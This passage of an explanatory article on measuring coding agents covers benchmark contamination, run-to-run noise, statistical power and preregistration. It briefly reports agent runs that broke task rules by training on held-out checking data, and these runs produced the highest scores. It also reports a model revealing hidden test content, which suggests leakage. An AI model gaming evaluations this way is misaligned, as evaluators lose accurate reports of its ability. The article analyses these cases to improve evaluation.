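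That is a lot of overlap, but it could occur without contamination. Refactoring mostly moves existing code, and most of these tasks specify the new structure, so two programmers working independently would write many of the same lines. The comparison can also miss contamination, because a model can memorize how a fix works and implement it with different code.

### Searching for the answer in the training data

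BenchChecker, Wu and colleagues' method, works in two stages. The first tests whether a project was in the model's training data. It picks pieces of code that recur within the project, are rare elsewhere and are hard to guess from context. The evaluator gives the model the beginning of each piece and counts how often it produces the right next word. Wu and colleagues put the success rate at about 8% for Python projects that a model has not seen. In a simplified version of the test with 100 independent pieces, a model that had never seen the project would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of at least 20 successes.

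The second stage checks the last public version of the project before the model's training cutoff and marks the task as contaminated if the fix is still there. Wu and colleagues tested the method on three open models with known training data. On SWE-bench Verified, it caught about 98% of the contaminated tasks and wrongly flagged no more than about 10% of the clean ones.

The second stage does not query the model, and every closed model in the study passed the first stage for every project. The labels for those models therefore show only that a fix was available to learn, not whether the model learned it. Most "clean" tasks are old issues whose fixes programmers later rewrote or removed, but a model may still have seen them in older copies of the code or in discussions.

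Wu and colleagues then removed the contaminated tasks and recalculated the scores of published agents. Among the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, the score fell most for an agent that combines the OpenHands scaffold with Claude 4 Sonnet. It solved 352 of the 500 tasks (70.4%) but only 108 of the 174 clean ones (62.1%), a relative drop of 11.8%. In the formula, c is 0.65, q is 0.75 and p is 0.62, so the estimated error is 8.3 percentage points.

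Wu and colleagues used the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, which covers other programming languages. The largest relative drop there was 55.9%, far more than for the agent on SWE-benchVerified, but the drop in points was almost the same. The score fell 8.7 points, from 15.6% to 6.9%. This result also rests on very few successes, since the agent solved 20 of 128 tasks overall and 4 of the 58 clean ones.

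Part of the drop on SWE-bench Verified comes from task difficulty rather than memorization. Tasks that take a human one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the clean tasks, so the clean tasks are harder on average. Reweighting the OpenHands agent's results on clean tasks to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulties raises its score to 65.1% and shrinks the gap from 8.3 points to 5.3. For the best agent on the list, the same correction shrinks the gap from 4.1 points to 1.2. The standard error of a score on 174 tasks is more than 3 points, so chance could explain much of the remaining gap.

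The relative drop was 42.5% for the best agent using GPT-4, a 2023 model, and 5.2% for the best agent of 2025. Wu and colleagues concluded that newer models rely less on memory and that the benchmark still reflects real progress, but OpenAI concluded that improvements increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark.

Recent gains on a code benchmark could depend heavily on memorization even if most of the total score does not. A strong model can solve most fair tasks without having seen them, so contamination inflates its average score less. Many of the tasks it still fails have faulty tests, and memorization helps most on those.

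The most direct evidence of contamination comes from base models, which have not yet had the later stages of training that turn them into assistants. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four open base models a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, in order and with the reference answers.

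On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems together with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The ERNIE model also reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from one of the problems. None of this text was in the input, so the output is hard to explain without exposure to the benchmark.

False alarms are still possible. On WinoGrande, a language test, all four models reproduced 13% to 14% of the questions, probably because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word. A model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it during training.

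The method can also miss contamination, and Qin and colleagues stress that finding no matches does not prove the training data is clean. For example, HumanEval+ uses the HumanEval problems with more tests and revised reference solutions. The ERNIE model reproduced only 6% of HumanEval+ under the same strict rule, although its training data evidently included almost all of the original problems.

To measure the effect on scores, Qin and colleagues counted every reproduced question as wrong. The ERNIE model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. Its HumanEval score fell from 100% to 4%. This adjustment assumes the model could not have solved any reproduced task without having seen it, so it gives an upper limit on the error from those tasks. If the model could have solved 90% of the reproduced HumanEval problems without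 having seen them, contamination raised its score by about 10 points, not 96.

Evaluators cannot use this method on a closed model whose base version is unavailable, but finished models sometimes reveal hidden material in other ways. Qin and colleagues also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. While working on 9 of 63 tasks, the model stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on 1 of 63.

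In a task that asks for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four voice ranges exactly as the hidden tests define them. Music textbooks also give such ranges, so one such match could be a good guess. The contrast with Kimi K3 is stronger evidence of contamination.

### Disguising the code

Chen and colleagues also measured how an agent performs when the project is disguised. They reworded the issue, renamed files and functions, changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote code near the fault so that it looked different but behaved the same. In Django, for instance, the class `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated the agent's commands and its final patch back to the original names, so the tests stayed the same.

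The disguise lowered pass@1 for all four models, by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. The largest drop was for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which Chen and colleagues tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage.

For the three models tested on each change separately, rewording the issue lowered the score by at most 2 points, while new names alone lowered it by 6 to 7. The agents apparently relied more on familiarity with the project than on recognising the text of the task. On one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original code and 217 in the disguised version to produce the same patch.

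To check whether unfamiliar names simply make code harder to understand, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

This supports their view that the disguise removes familiarity without making the tasks harder, but the check is weak. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on the older tasks. The same proportion of 19 would be four or five tasks, which chance variation between runs could easily hide. Chen and colleagues also reported this check for only one model.

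Other evaluators change the task itself. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from another coding benchmark and updates the tests to match. When Qin and colleagues ran it, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones. The altered tasks may be harder, so part of this drop could occur even in a model that had never seen the originals.

### Does a low score rule out memorisation?

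Researchers sometimes argue that their model cannot have memorised a benchmark because it scored badly. Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026), in *ASAD*, tested a system of cooperating agents on Defects4J, a well-known collection of Java bugs. They write that memorised solutions would have produced nearly perfect repair rates, whereas their best rate was 32.5%.

This would follow only if the model had memorised nearly every task. Suppose it had seen a quarter of the tasks and solved 90% of those. It would then need to solve only about 13% of the rest to reach 32.5% overall. If the seen tasks are no easier than the others, its score without contamination would also be about 13%, and the published score would be about two and a half times that. This is plausible, since Wu and colleagues found 71.8% of the Defects4J fixes in The Stack v2.

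A low score limits the share of tasks the model can have seen, because that share (c) multiplied by the model's success rate on those tasks (q) cannot exceed the score. If the score is 32.5% and q is 90%, the model can have seen at most 36% of the tasks. But a given number of memorised tasks distorts a low score by a larger proportion than a high one.

Majdoub and colleagues have two better arguments. They cite a study in which newer models, including the Llama 3 family they used, showed less evidence of memorising Defects4J than older ones. They also found that their system beat simpler ways of using the same models. Contamination affects this comparison less because both sides use a model that has seen the same data. It still has some effect, because a system that makes several attempts gives the model more chances to produce a memorised fix.

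### Does recalling a fix prove that the score is too high?

Recall shows that c is above zero. The score is too high only if q is also above p, meaning that memory helps the model pass tasks it would otherwise fail.

One of OpenAI's own examples shows that remembering a fix doesn't guarantee passing the tests. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer on `django__django-11451` as the exact gold patch, but the published answer puts the two lines at the top of the function. That is too early for sites that identify people by email address, so the patch would fail Django's tests. A model with no memory of the fix has a good chance of doing better by reading the ticket and the code.

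The Astropy fix that OpenAI asked Claude Opus 4.5 about deletes a few lines. The model recited the old code, which every agent can read when it works on the task. In Song's experiment, the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, attempted the same task five times, and all five patches failed the tests.

Wu and colleagues looked at 30 tasks that all of the top ten agents failed even though the fixes were probably in their training data. In 16 of them, the agents changed the wrong part of the code. One of these tasks, from Django, needs a one-line change to a function that returns the name of a time zone, but the best agent on the leaderboard rewrote a different time zone function in another file.

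## How much do scores change when nothing else does?

Non-determinism raises a score on one run and lowers it on the next, so repeating the test reveals the error and, with enough runs, averages it out. Repetition doesn't remove the error from contamination, which pushes scores up each time. The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how much scores vary between runs and how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect.

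### Where the randomness comes from

Sampling is the most obvious source of variation, since a different random draw of tokens gives a different text. A temperature of zero removes this randomness, but the output can still vary between runs because the scores the model assigns to tokens can change slightly.

Scores change because computers round, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer rounds every number to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model adds thousands of numbers to score each token, and the order still affects the last digits.

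Rounding would not make results vary between runs if the numbers were always added in the same order. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He shows that a graphics processor (GPU) can multiply the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times and get identical answers. The order changes with the server's workload, because a server processes requests from many users in batches, and its software may split up the sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. A user's output therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the server.

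A tiny change in the scores usually leaves the same token with the highest score, but it can change which token ranks first when two are almost equal. Horace He asked an open-weight model 1,000 times, at a temperature of zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

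He then changed the software so that it adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can accept that delay, but customers of a closed model don't control the server.

Different hardware also gives different results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that output at a temperature of zero varies across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Storing each number with 32 bits instead of the usual 16 removes nearly all of the variation, but doubles the memory the model needs.

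Agents add further sources of variation in scores because they run commands on a real machine. A command that finishes in time on an idle machine can time out on a busy one, and the agent receives an error message instead of a result. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), which summarises an experiment by Anthropic, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the machines with the most and the fewest resources. Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mainly prevented spurious failures. Increasing them further helped agents solve tasks they could not solve before. The developers of Terminal-Bench have since recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, which reduced timeouts.

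### How one word changes the result

A single different token matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent acts on what it writes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same SWE-bench Verified tasks token by token in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Two attempts by the open-weight model DeepSWE-preview typically diverged at the fifth token at a temperature of 1 and at the 56th at a temperature of 0, still very early in an attempt that runs to thousands of tokens.

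One of their examples is `django__django-9296`, a small addition to the Django class that splits long lists into pages. Another open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, attempted it twice at a temperature of zero. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. It then wrote that it would "search" for the class in one attempt and "check" the source code in the other. After writing "search", it looked inside only one file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. After writing "check", it looked through the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

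The example shows that an agent can both pass and fail a task under identical settings, but the choice of "search" or "check" may not have decided the outcome. Once two attempts differ, the model works from different text at every later step, and any of those steps could have led to the mistake.

### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason and colleagues combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and ran each combination at two temperatures, zero and the one the model's developers recommend. They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

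The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in the scaffold R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, but single runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average, is a better measure. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations, with a median of 1.5.

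Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread, and Bjarnason and colleagues note that it sometimes made the spread larger. For example, the standard deviation for Qwen3-32B in their own minimal scaffold rose from 0.7 to 1.2. But a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is accurate only to within about a quarter of its value, so chance could explain that increase.

Setting the temperature to zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in the minimal scaffold from 31.4%, at its recommended temperature, to 20.4%. An evaluator who does this to reduce noise may therefore measure a much weaker agent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against the practice for this reason, and also because it can turn randomness into fixed differences between questions, which repeated runs cannot average out. For example, a question that a model answers correctly 60% of the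 time may become one it always gets right, and a question at 40% one it always gets wrong.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the noise, because small differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this. Each task counts only as a pass or a fail, so if tasks succeed or fail independently, the standard deviation between runs cannot exceed √(p(1 − p)/N) for an average score p on N tasks. With 500 tasks and an average score of 63%, the limit is 2.2 points, however long the tasks are.

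### Solved once or solved every time

Repeated runs also show whether an agent solves the same tasks each time. Two measures describe this. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

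where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The evaluator then averages over all tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 attempts. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten attempts. In 15 of them both failed, so pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 67%. In 6 of them both succeeded, so pass^2 is 6/45, or 13%. For k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate, 40%.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five attempts, it therefore solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, failed 47.1% every time, and solved the remaining 37.4% on some attempts but not others, depending on luck. If it had had the same 34.4% chance of success on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 below 1%, so the tasks clearly differ in difficulty.

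A stronger agent, the model Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold, was more consistent. Its pass@1 was 63.5%, its pass@5 76.2% and its pass^5 49.1%, so it solved 27.1% of tasks in some runs but not others.

The right measure depends on the user. A programmer with a reliable test for success can let the agent try five times and keep the patch that works, so pass@5 describes what she gets. Someone who cannot tell a good patch from a bad one needs an agent that succeeds every time, and pass^5 comes closer to measuring that. Comparing one agent's pass@5 with another's pass@1 is misleading, since DeepSWE-preview itself scores 18.5 points higher on pass@5 than on pass@1.

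### Fifty-two runs on one task

A company choosing an agent often cares about its own task rather than an average over 500 tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) examines one such task in depth. An agent receives a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and edits it to improve the predictions. The score, AUC, is the probability that the final program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The original program scores 0.7148.

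In one study, researchers paired three agent programs with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Excluding ten runs that broke the task's rules, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. Scores from identical runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Two runs of the same pairing therefore often differed by more than the averages of the best and worst pairings did.

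Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then calculated how often a small comparison would mislead. If a team runs two agent programs three times each on the same model and compares the averages, the weaker program comes out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, compared with 50% for a coin toss. To detect the largest difference they saw between agent programs on each model, a team would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each program. Smaller differences would require more runs.

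These numbers do not apply to a benchmark score, because averaging over 500 tasks reduces much of the noise from individual tasks. They also depend on how similar the agents are. If two agents differ by a third of the typical gap between identical runs, a company may reasonably not care which is better, but three runs are not enough to tell.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Evaluators can use statistical power to choose the number of runs, as psychologists do to choose the number of participants. If an evaluator runs each of two systems n times, and single-run scores have a standard deviation of s, each system's average score has a standard error of s/√n. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n).

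To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. But if the true gain d were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would fall short half the time. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average 20% of the time. For 80% power, the true gain therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

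d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a gain of 2 points needs 2 × 7.84 × 2.25 / 4, or about 9 runs of each system. A gain of 1 point needs about 36, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the requirement for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations they had observed:

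| True gain | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The smallest entries are too optimistic. The formula treats s as known, and nobody can estimate the spread between runs from a single run.

With one run per system and s at 1.5 points, the power to detect a true gain of 2 points is only about 16%. Two identical systems would differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time. As in psychology, low power exaggerates the effects that reach significance. Here a difference must be about 4.2 points to be significant, so a true gain of 2 points that passes the test will look at least twice as large as it is.

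### The error from having only 500 tasks

More runs reveal more precisely how an agent does on these 500 tasks. A claim about fixing Python issues in general faces a further error, because another 500 issues might have been easier or harder. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, separate the two errors in one formula, which in words is

variance of the score = (variance between tasks) / N + (variance within tasks) / (N × k)

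where N is the number of tasks and k the number of attempts at each. More attempts shrink only the second term.

Near a score of 63%, the usual standard error for one run on 500 tasks is about 2.2 points, which already includes the variation between runs. For Devstral-2 in the minimal scaffold, that variation contributes 1.1 points and the choice of tasks about 1.9 (the squares of the two errors add up to the square of the total). Averaging ten runs instead of using one would therefore lower its total standard error only from 2.2 to 1.9 points.

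Comparing two agents is easier than measuring one, provided both attempt the same tasks. When two students take different exams, one may score higher because the questions were easier, which can't happen if they take the same exam. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the agents' scores on each task, then the standard error of those differences. This paired comparison cancels out whatever makes a task easy or hard for both agents.

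Suppose agent A solves 331 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 315, a gap of 3.2 points. The two totals alone give a standard error of 3.0 points for the difference, so the gap could easily be luck. If the task-by-task results show that the agents' results differ on only 40 tasks, of which A solved 28 and B solved 12, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the gap is significant. If they differ on 100 tasks, split 58 to 42, the standard error is 2.0 points and the gap is not significant. Readers can't do this calculation from a release document that gives only percentages.

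*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applied paired comparison to published results on SWE-bench Verified. For agents with similar scores and one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference between two agents' scores was about as large as that of a single score. Two agents scoring near 63% must therefore differ by about 4 points for the gap to be statistically significant.

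Pairing helps most when combined with repeated runs. Wang compared two versions of a model that were trained differently from the same starting point. An unpaired comparison showed no meaningful difference. Pairing the tasks put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance, and averaging over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5. The same tasks are hard for such closely related models, so pairing removes most of the error from the choice of tasks, and repetition reduces the rest.

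Even these standard errors may be too small. They are calculated as if the tasks were independent, but the 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, and an agent that is good at working with Django may do better on all the Django tasks. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluation software were 40% to 60% too small.

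Many evaluation reports include no error estimates. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers included any statistical test. When developers do draw error bars, they usually extend them one standard error each way. These bars cover the true value about 68% of the time, but many readers will mistake them for the 95% intervals common in other sciences.

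### Reporting the best run

An evaluator can raise an agent's reported score without improving the agent by running it ten times and publishing the highest result. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.3 points if the standard deviation is 1.5 points. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 22.3% at a temperature of zero, and its best run reached 25.2%. For DeepSWE-preview in the minimal scaffold at its recommended temperature, the best run was only 1 point above the average.

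Choosing the best run distorts comparisons even more. If a researcher runs a new method ten times and an equally good older method once, the new method's best score will be higher 91% of the time, because the older method has only a 1 in 11 chance of producing the highest of the 11 scores. This is p-hacking without any change to the analysis, and readers cannot detect it unless the researcher discloses the number of runs.

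A run may also score highest because it broke the task's rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study, 10 of the 312 runs did so, for example by training the program on data reserved for checking it, and those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs. The top score was 0.8293, while the best run that followed the rules reached 0.7695.

Picking the best of several attempts is sensible when the aim is a good program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discarded the attempts that broke the rules, chose among the rest using one set of flights, and measured the chosen program on another set. Making three attempts instead of one raised the typical result by 0.0081, nearly as much as the whole spread between the six pairings. It is therefore a mistake to present the selected result as what the agent achieves in a single attempt.

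### What repetition costs

Low statistical power is easier to fix in model evaluation than in psychology. A psychologist who needs more data has to recruit more people, because participants remember questions they have already answered. An evaluator can give a model the same question many times, since earlier attempts don't affect later ones unless the evaluator supplies them. Wang notes that this lets evaluators measure the randomness in individual answers directly, which is rarely possible with people or medical treatments.

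But running an agent benchmark can be expensive. The 120 full runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 213 million per run. Detecting a gain of 2 points takes nine runs of each system, or about 3.8 billion tokens in total. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $3,800, and detecting a gain of 1 point would cost about $15,000. A company that trains frontier models can easily afford this, but a university group that wants to test ten variations of a scaffold may not be able to. Costs also vary widely with the set-up. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that, at list prices, one run of their task cost $0.08 with one agent program and $1.86 with another that used the same model.

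Some evaluators try to save money by running fewer tasks. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) searched the 113 tasks of the DeepSWE benchmark (not the model DeepSWE-preview) for those whose result in a single run reliably tracks an agent's score on the whole benchmark. Only 22 tasks met even a modest standard when Conn gave partial credit for the share of new tests passed, and 11 did when tasks were scored as pass or fail.

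Conn then used a small set of selected tasks to improve an agent's instructions, spending $27.86 on 13 evaluations. The final version cost 58% less to run, a clear result (p = 0.008). Its score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but the test had too little power to distinguish a gain of that size from luck (p = 0.326).

The number of tasks in a benchmark also limits precision, whatever the budget. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 66 tasks in the benchmark's current version. At a score of 50%, the standard error for one run is about 6 points, and repeated runs can remove only part of it. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the standard formula understates the uncertainty for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

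### Do large gaps survive the noise?

Many models differ by far more than 2 points, so this variation matters little when choosing between them. In the minimal scaffold, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%, and any single run of each would have ranked them correctly. The rise in the best published score on SWE-bench Verified from 74.9% to 80.9% is also more than twice its standard error, even without pairing, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though contamination remains a possible explanation.

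Rankings can also look steadier than they are. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re repaired faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which raised some scores by up to 12 points. They describe the ranking of 19 agents as stable, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new rankings, where 1 means identical order. But if nine separate pairs of neighbours had swapped places, the correlation would still have been 0.984. The repairs therefore reshuffled the ranking more than that, although the strong agents stayed well ahead of the weak ones.

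The objection fails for the small differences that are common in research papers and at the top of leaderboards. A researcher who adds a component to a scaffold may hope for a gain of 2 or 3 points, and a new model may lead its closest rival by 1. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on a web development benchmark, and the top two, Fable 5 and Kimi K3, scored 0.694 and 0.684 on a scale from 0 to 1. A real difference can also be too small for a single run to detect reliably. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced a model with a larger one from the same family, the average score rose by seven standard errors, which leaves almost no doubt that the larger model was better. A team that ran each model once would still have picked the smaller one 28% of the time.

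## Can an LLM evaluation be preregistered?

An evaluator who decides on the number of runs after seeing the scores can stop as soon as the preferred agent is ahead, without readers knowing. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers write down their hypothesis, sample size, main outcome, rules for excluding data and statistical test before they collect data. A registry such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted dates the plan. The researchers may still depart from the plan or analyse something else, as long as they say so.

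The plan protects readers only if the researchers write it before seeing the data. Suppose a psychologist could analyse an experiment in ten independent ways, and no real effect exists. If she registers one analysis in advance, her chance of a false positive is 5%. If she tries all ten first, the chance that at least one is significant is about 40%. She can then register that one and get the same result by rerunning it on the same data, so her registration does nothing to reduce the risk of a false positive, even though its date is genuine.

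### The evidence from medicine and psychology

The most striking evidence comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. The trials' investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

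Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Kaplan and Irvin argue that if the researchers hadn't been required to name a primary outcome in advance, they could have reported these benefits as their main results, and the share of positive trials might have stayed much the same.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other things that changed around 2000. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. The later trials more often measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which are harder to improve than blood pressure or the width of an artery. But the share that found a benefit fell even among trials with such events as their primary outcome, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

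Because registration arrived around 2000, the comparison cannot separate its effect from other possible causes, such as a shortage of effective new heart drugs. The 8% is also imprecise because it comes from only 25 trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment.

The evidence from psychology is weaker. Vaccaro cites three comparisons as signs that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but one found no clear difference. In that comparison, researchers matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, versus 68% in the others. The average effect was somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (a correlation of 0.29 versus 0.36), but chance could explain the difference. The preregistered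 studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants versus 116.

This comparison may hide a real difference, because the researchers counted only registered hypotheses in one group and nearly every reported result in the other. The other two comparisons included registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Less publication bias may therefore explain their higher share of null results.

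A plan also does little good if nobody compares it with the article. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from several fields in which researchers often departed from their registrations without disclosing it. Many other registrations were too vague to tell whether the researchers had followed them. In a survey of reviewers for medical journals, only 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Cummins and colleagues built a program that finds matching passages in a registration and an article, then uses an LLM to judge whether they agree. The user chooses what to compare and can check the quoted text.

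A paper that recommended preregistration showed why such checks are needed. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 86% of their replications had succeeded, and they credited practices such as large samples, preregistration and openness. *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) quotes an early critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, who objected that an observational study could not show that these practices had caused the high rate. The published critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, adds that the project had not originally set out to measure replicability.

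The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its notice listed analyses that the team had claimed to preregister but had not, and outcome measures chosen with knowledge of the data. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes reviewing the paper for the journal's investigation. The paper claimed that the team had also preregistered its pilot studies, but Jessica found only a handful of those registrations. Two reviewers had complained before publication about missing details on the pilots. One of them, Malte Elson, has since co-written *RegCheck*.

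The retraction shows that experts can publish a false claim of preregistration in a leading journal. Critics could prove the claim false because the project's files were public. The retraction provides little evidence about whether preregistration works when researchers follow it.

### Why a public benchmark is a problem

The data from a drug trial do not exist until patients take the drug, so the deadline for registering the trial is clear. By contrast, the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have been public since 2024, and anyone can query a released model within minutes. A researcher can therefore privately test 30 versions of a scaffold, register a hypothesis about the best one and run it again.

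The second run still has some value because results vary randomly between runs, but the tasks are the same. Suppose a researcher tries ten new prompts that are no better than the old one for Python issues in general. Some will happen to suit these 500 tasks. If this advantage has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across prompts, and random variation between runs has the same standard deviation, the observed gains will have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The best of the ten will then look about 3.3 points better than the old prompt, assuming the old prompt's score is known exactly. If the researcher registers that prompt and runs it again, she should expect a gain of about 1.6 points. The rerun removes the luck of the first run, but further runs would not remove the remaining gain, because it comes from the prompt's fit to these tasks.

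*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) discusses the problem through a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic points out that if registration must come before data collection, each dataset allows only one preregistered study, and few papers on language processing introduce a new dataset. The defender answers that this is a good reason to build new test sets, since a field can overfit to its old benchmarks.

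Vaccaro discusses a related objection by Horton and colleagues, who argue that preregistration suits experiments on people because these are expensive to repeat, but is of little use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because they make it easier to search for a wanted result. Vaccaro cites meta-analysis as a precedent, since researchers in that field widely register their plans in the PROSPERO database even though the studies they analyze are already published.

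This reply is a reason to restrain the search, but a plan written after the search is over cannot do that. The researcher must either disclose the search or run the final test on something they could not access during it.

### Disclosing the search and holding back data

Vaccaro's template relies mainly on disclosure. Researchers record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the limits on tokens and retries, and what they will do when a model refuses to answer. They also state how many prompts and which models they tried during development. A reader who learns that the registered prompt was the best of fifteen can discount the result accordingly.

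Vaccaro tested whether LLMs are prone to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate towards it, to show how much room researchers have to search for a result. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and analysis rules gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ran from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a check on robustness. Vaccaro concedes that a dishonest researcher can also lie about the search.

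*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part registration to protect the test data, meant for researchers who train and test their own models. Before training, the researcher registers the question, the outcome to predict, the measure of success and the simpler methods she will use for comparison. After training but before testing, she registers the finished model and any changes to the first plan, and states whether she has accessed the test data in any way.

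The first stage matters because changing the question can turn a failure into a success. In an example from Hofman and colleagues' research on social media, a model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because very few posts are shared that often. A model that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

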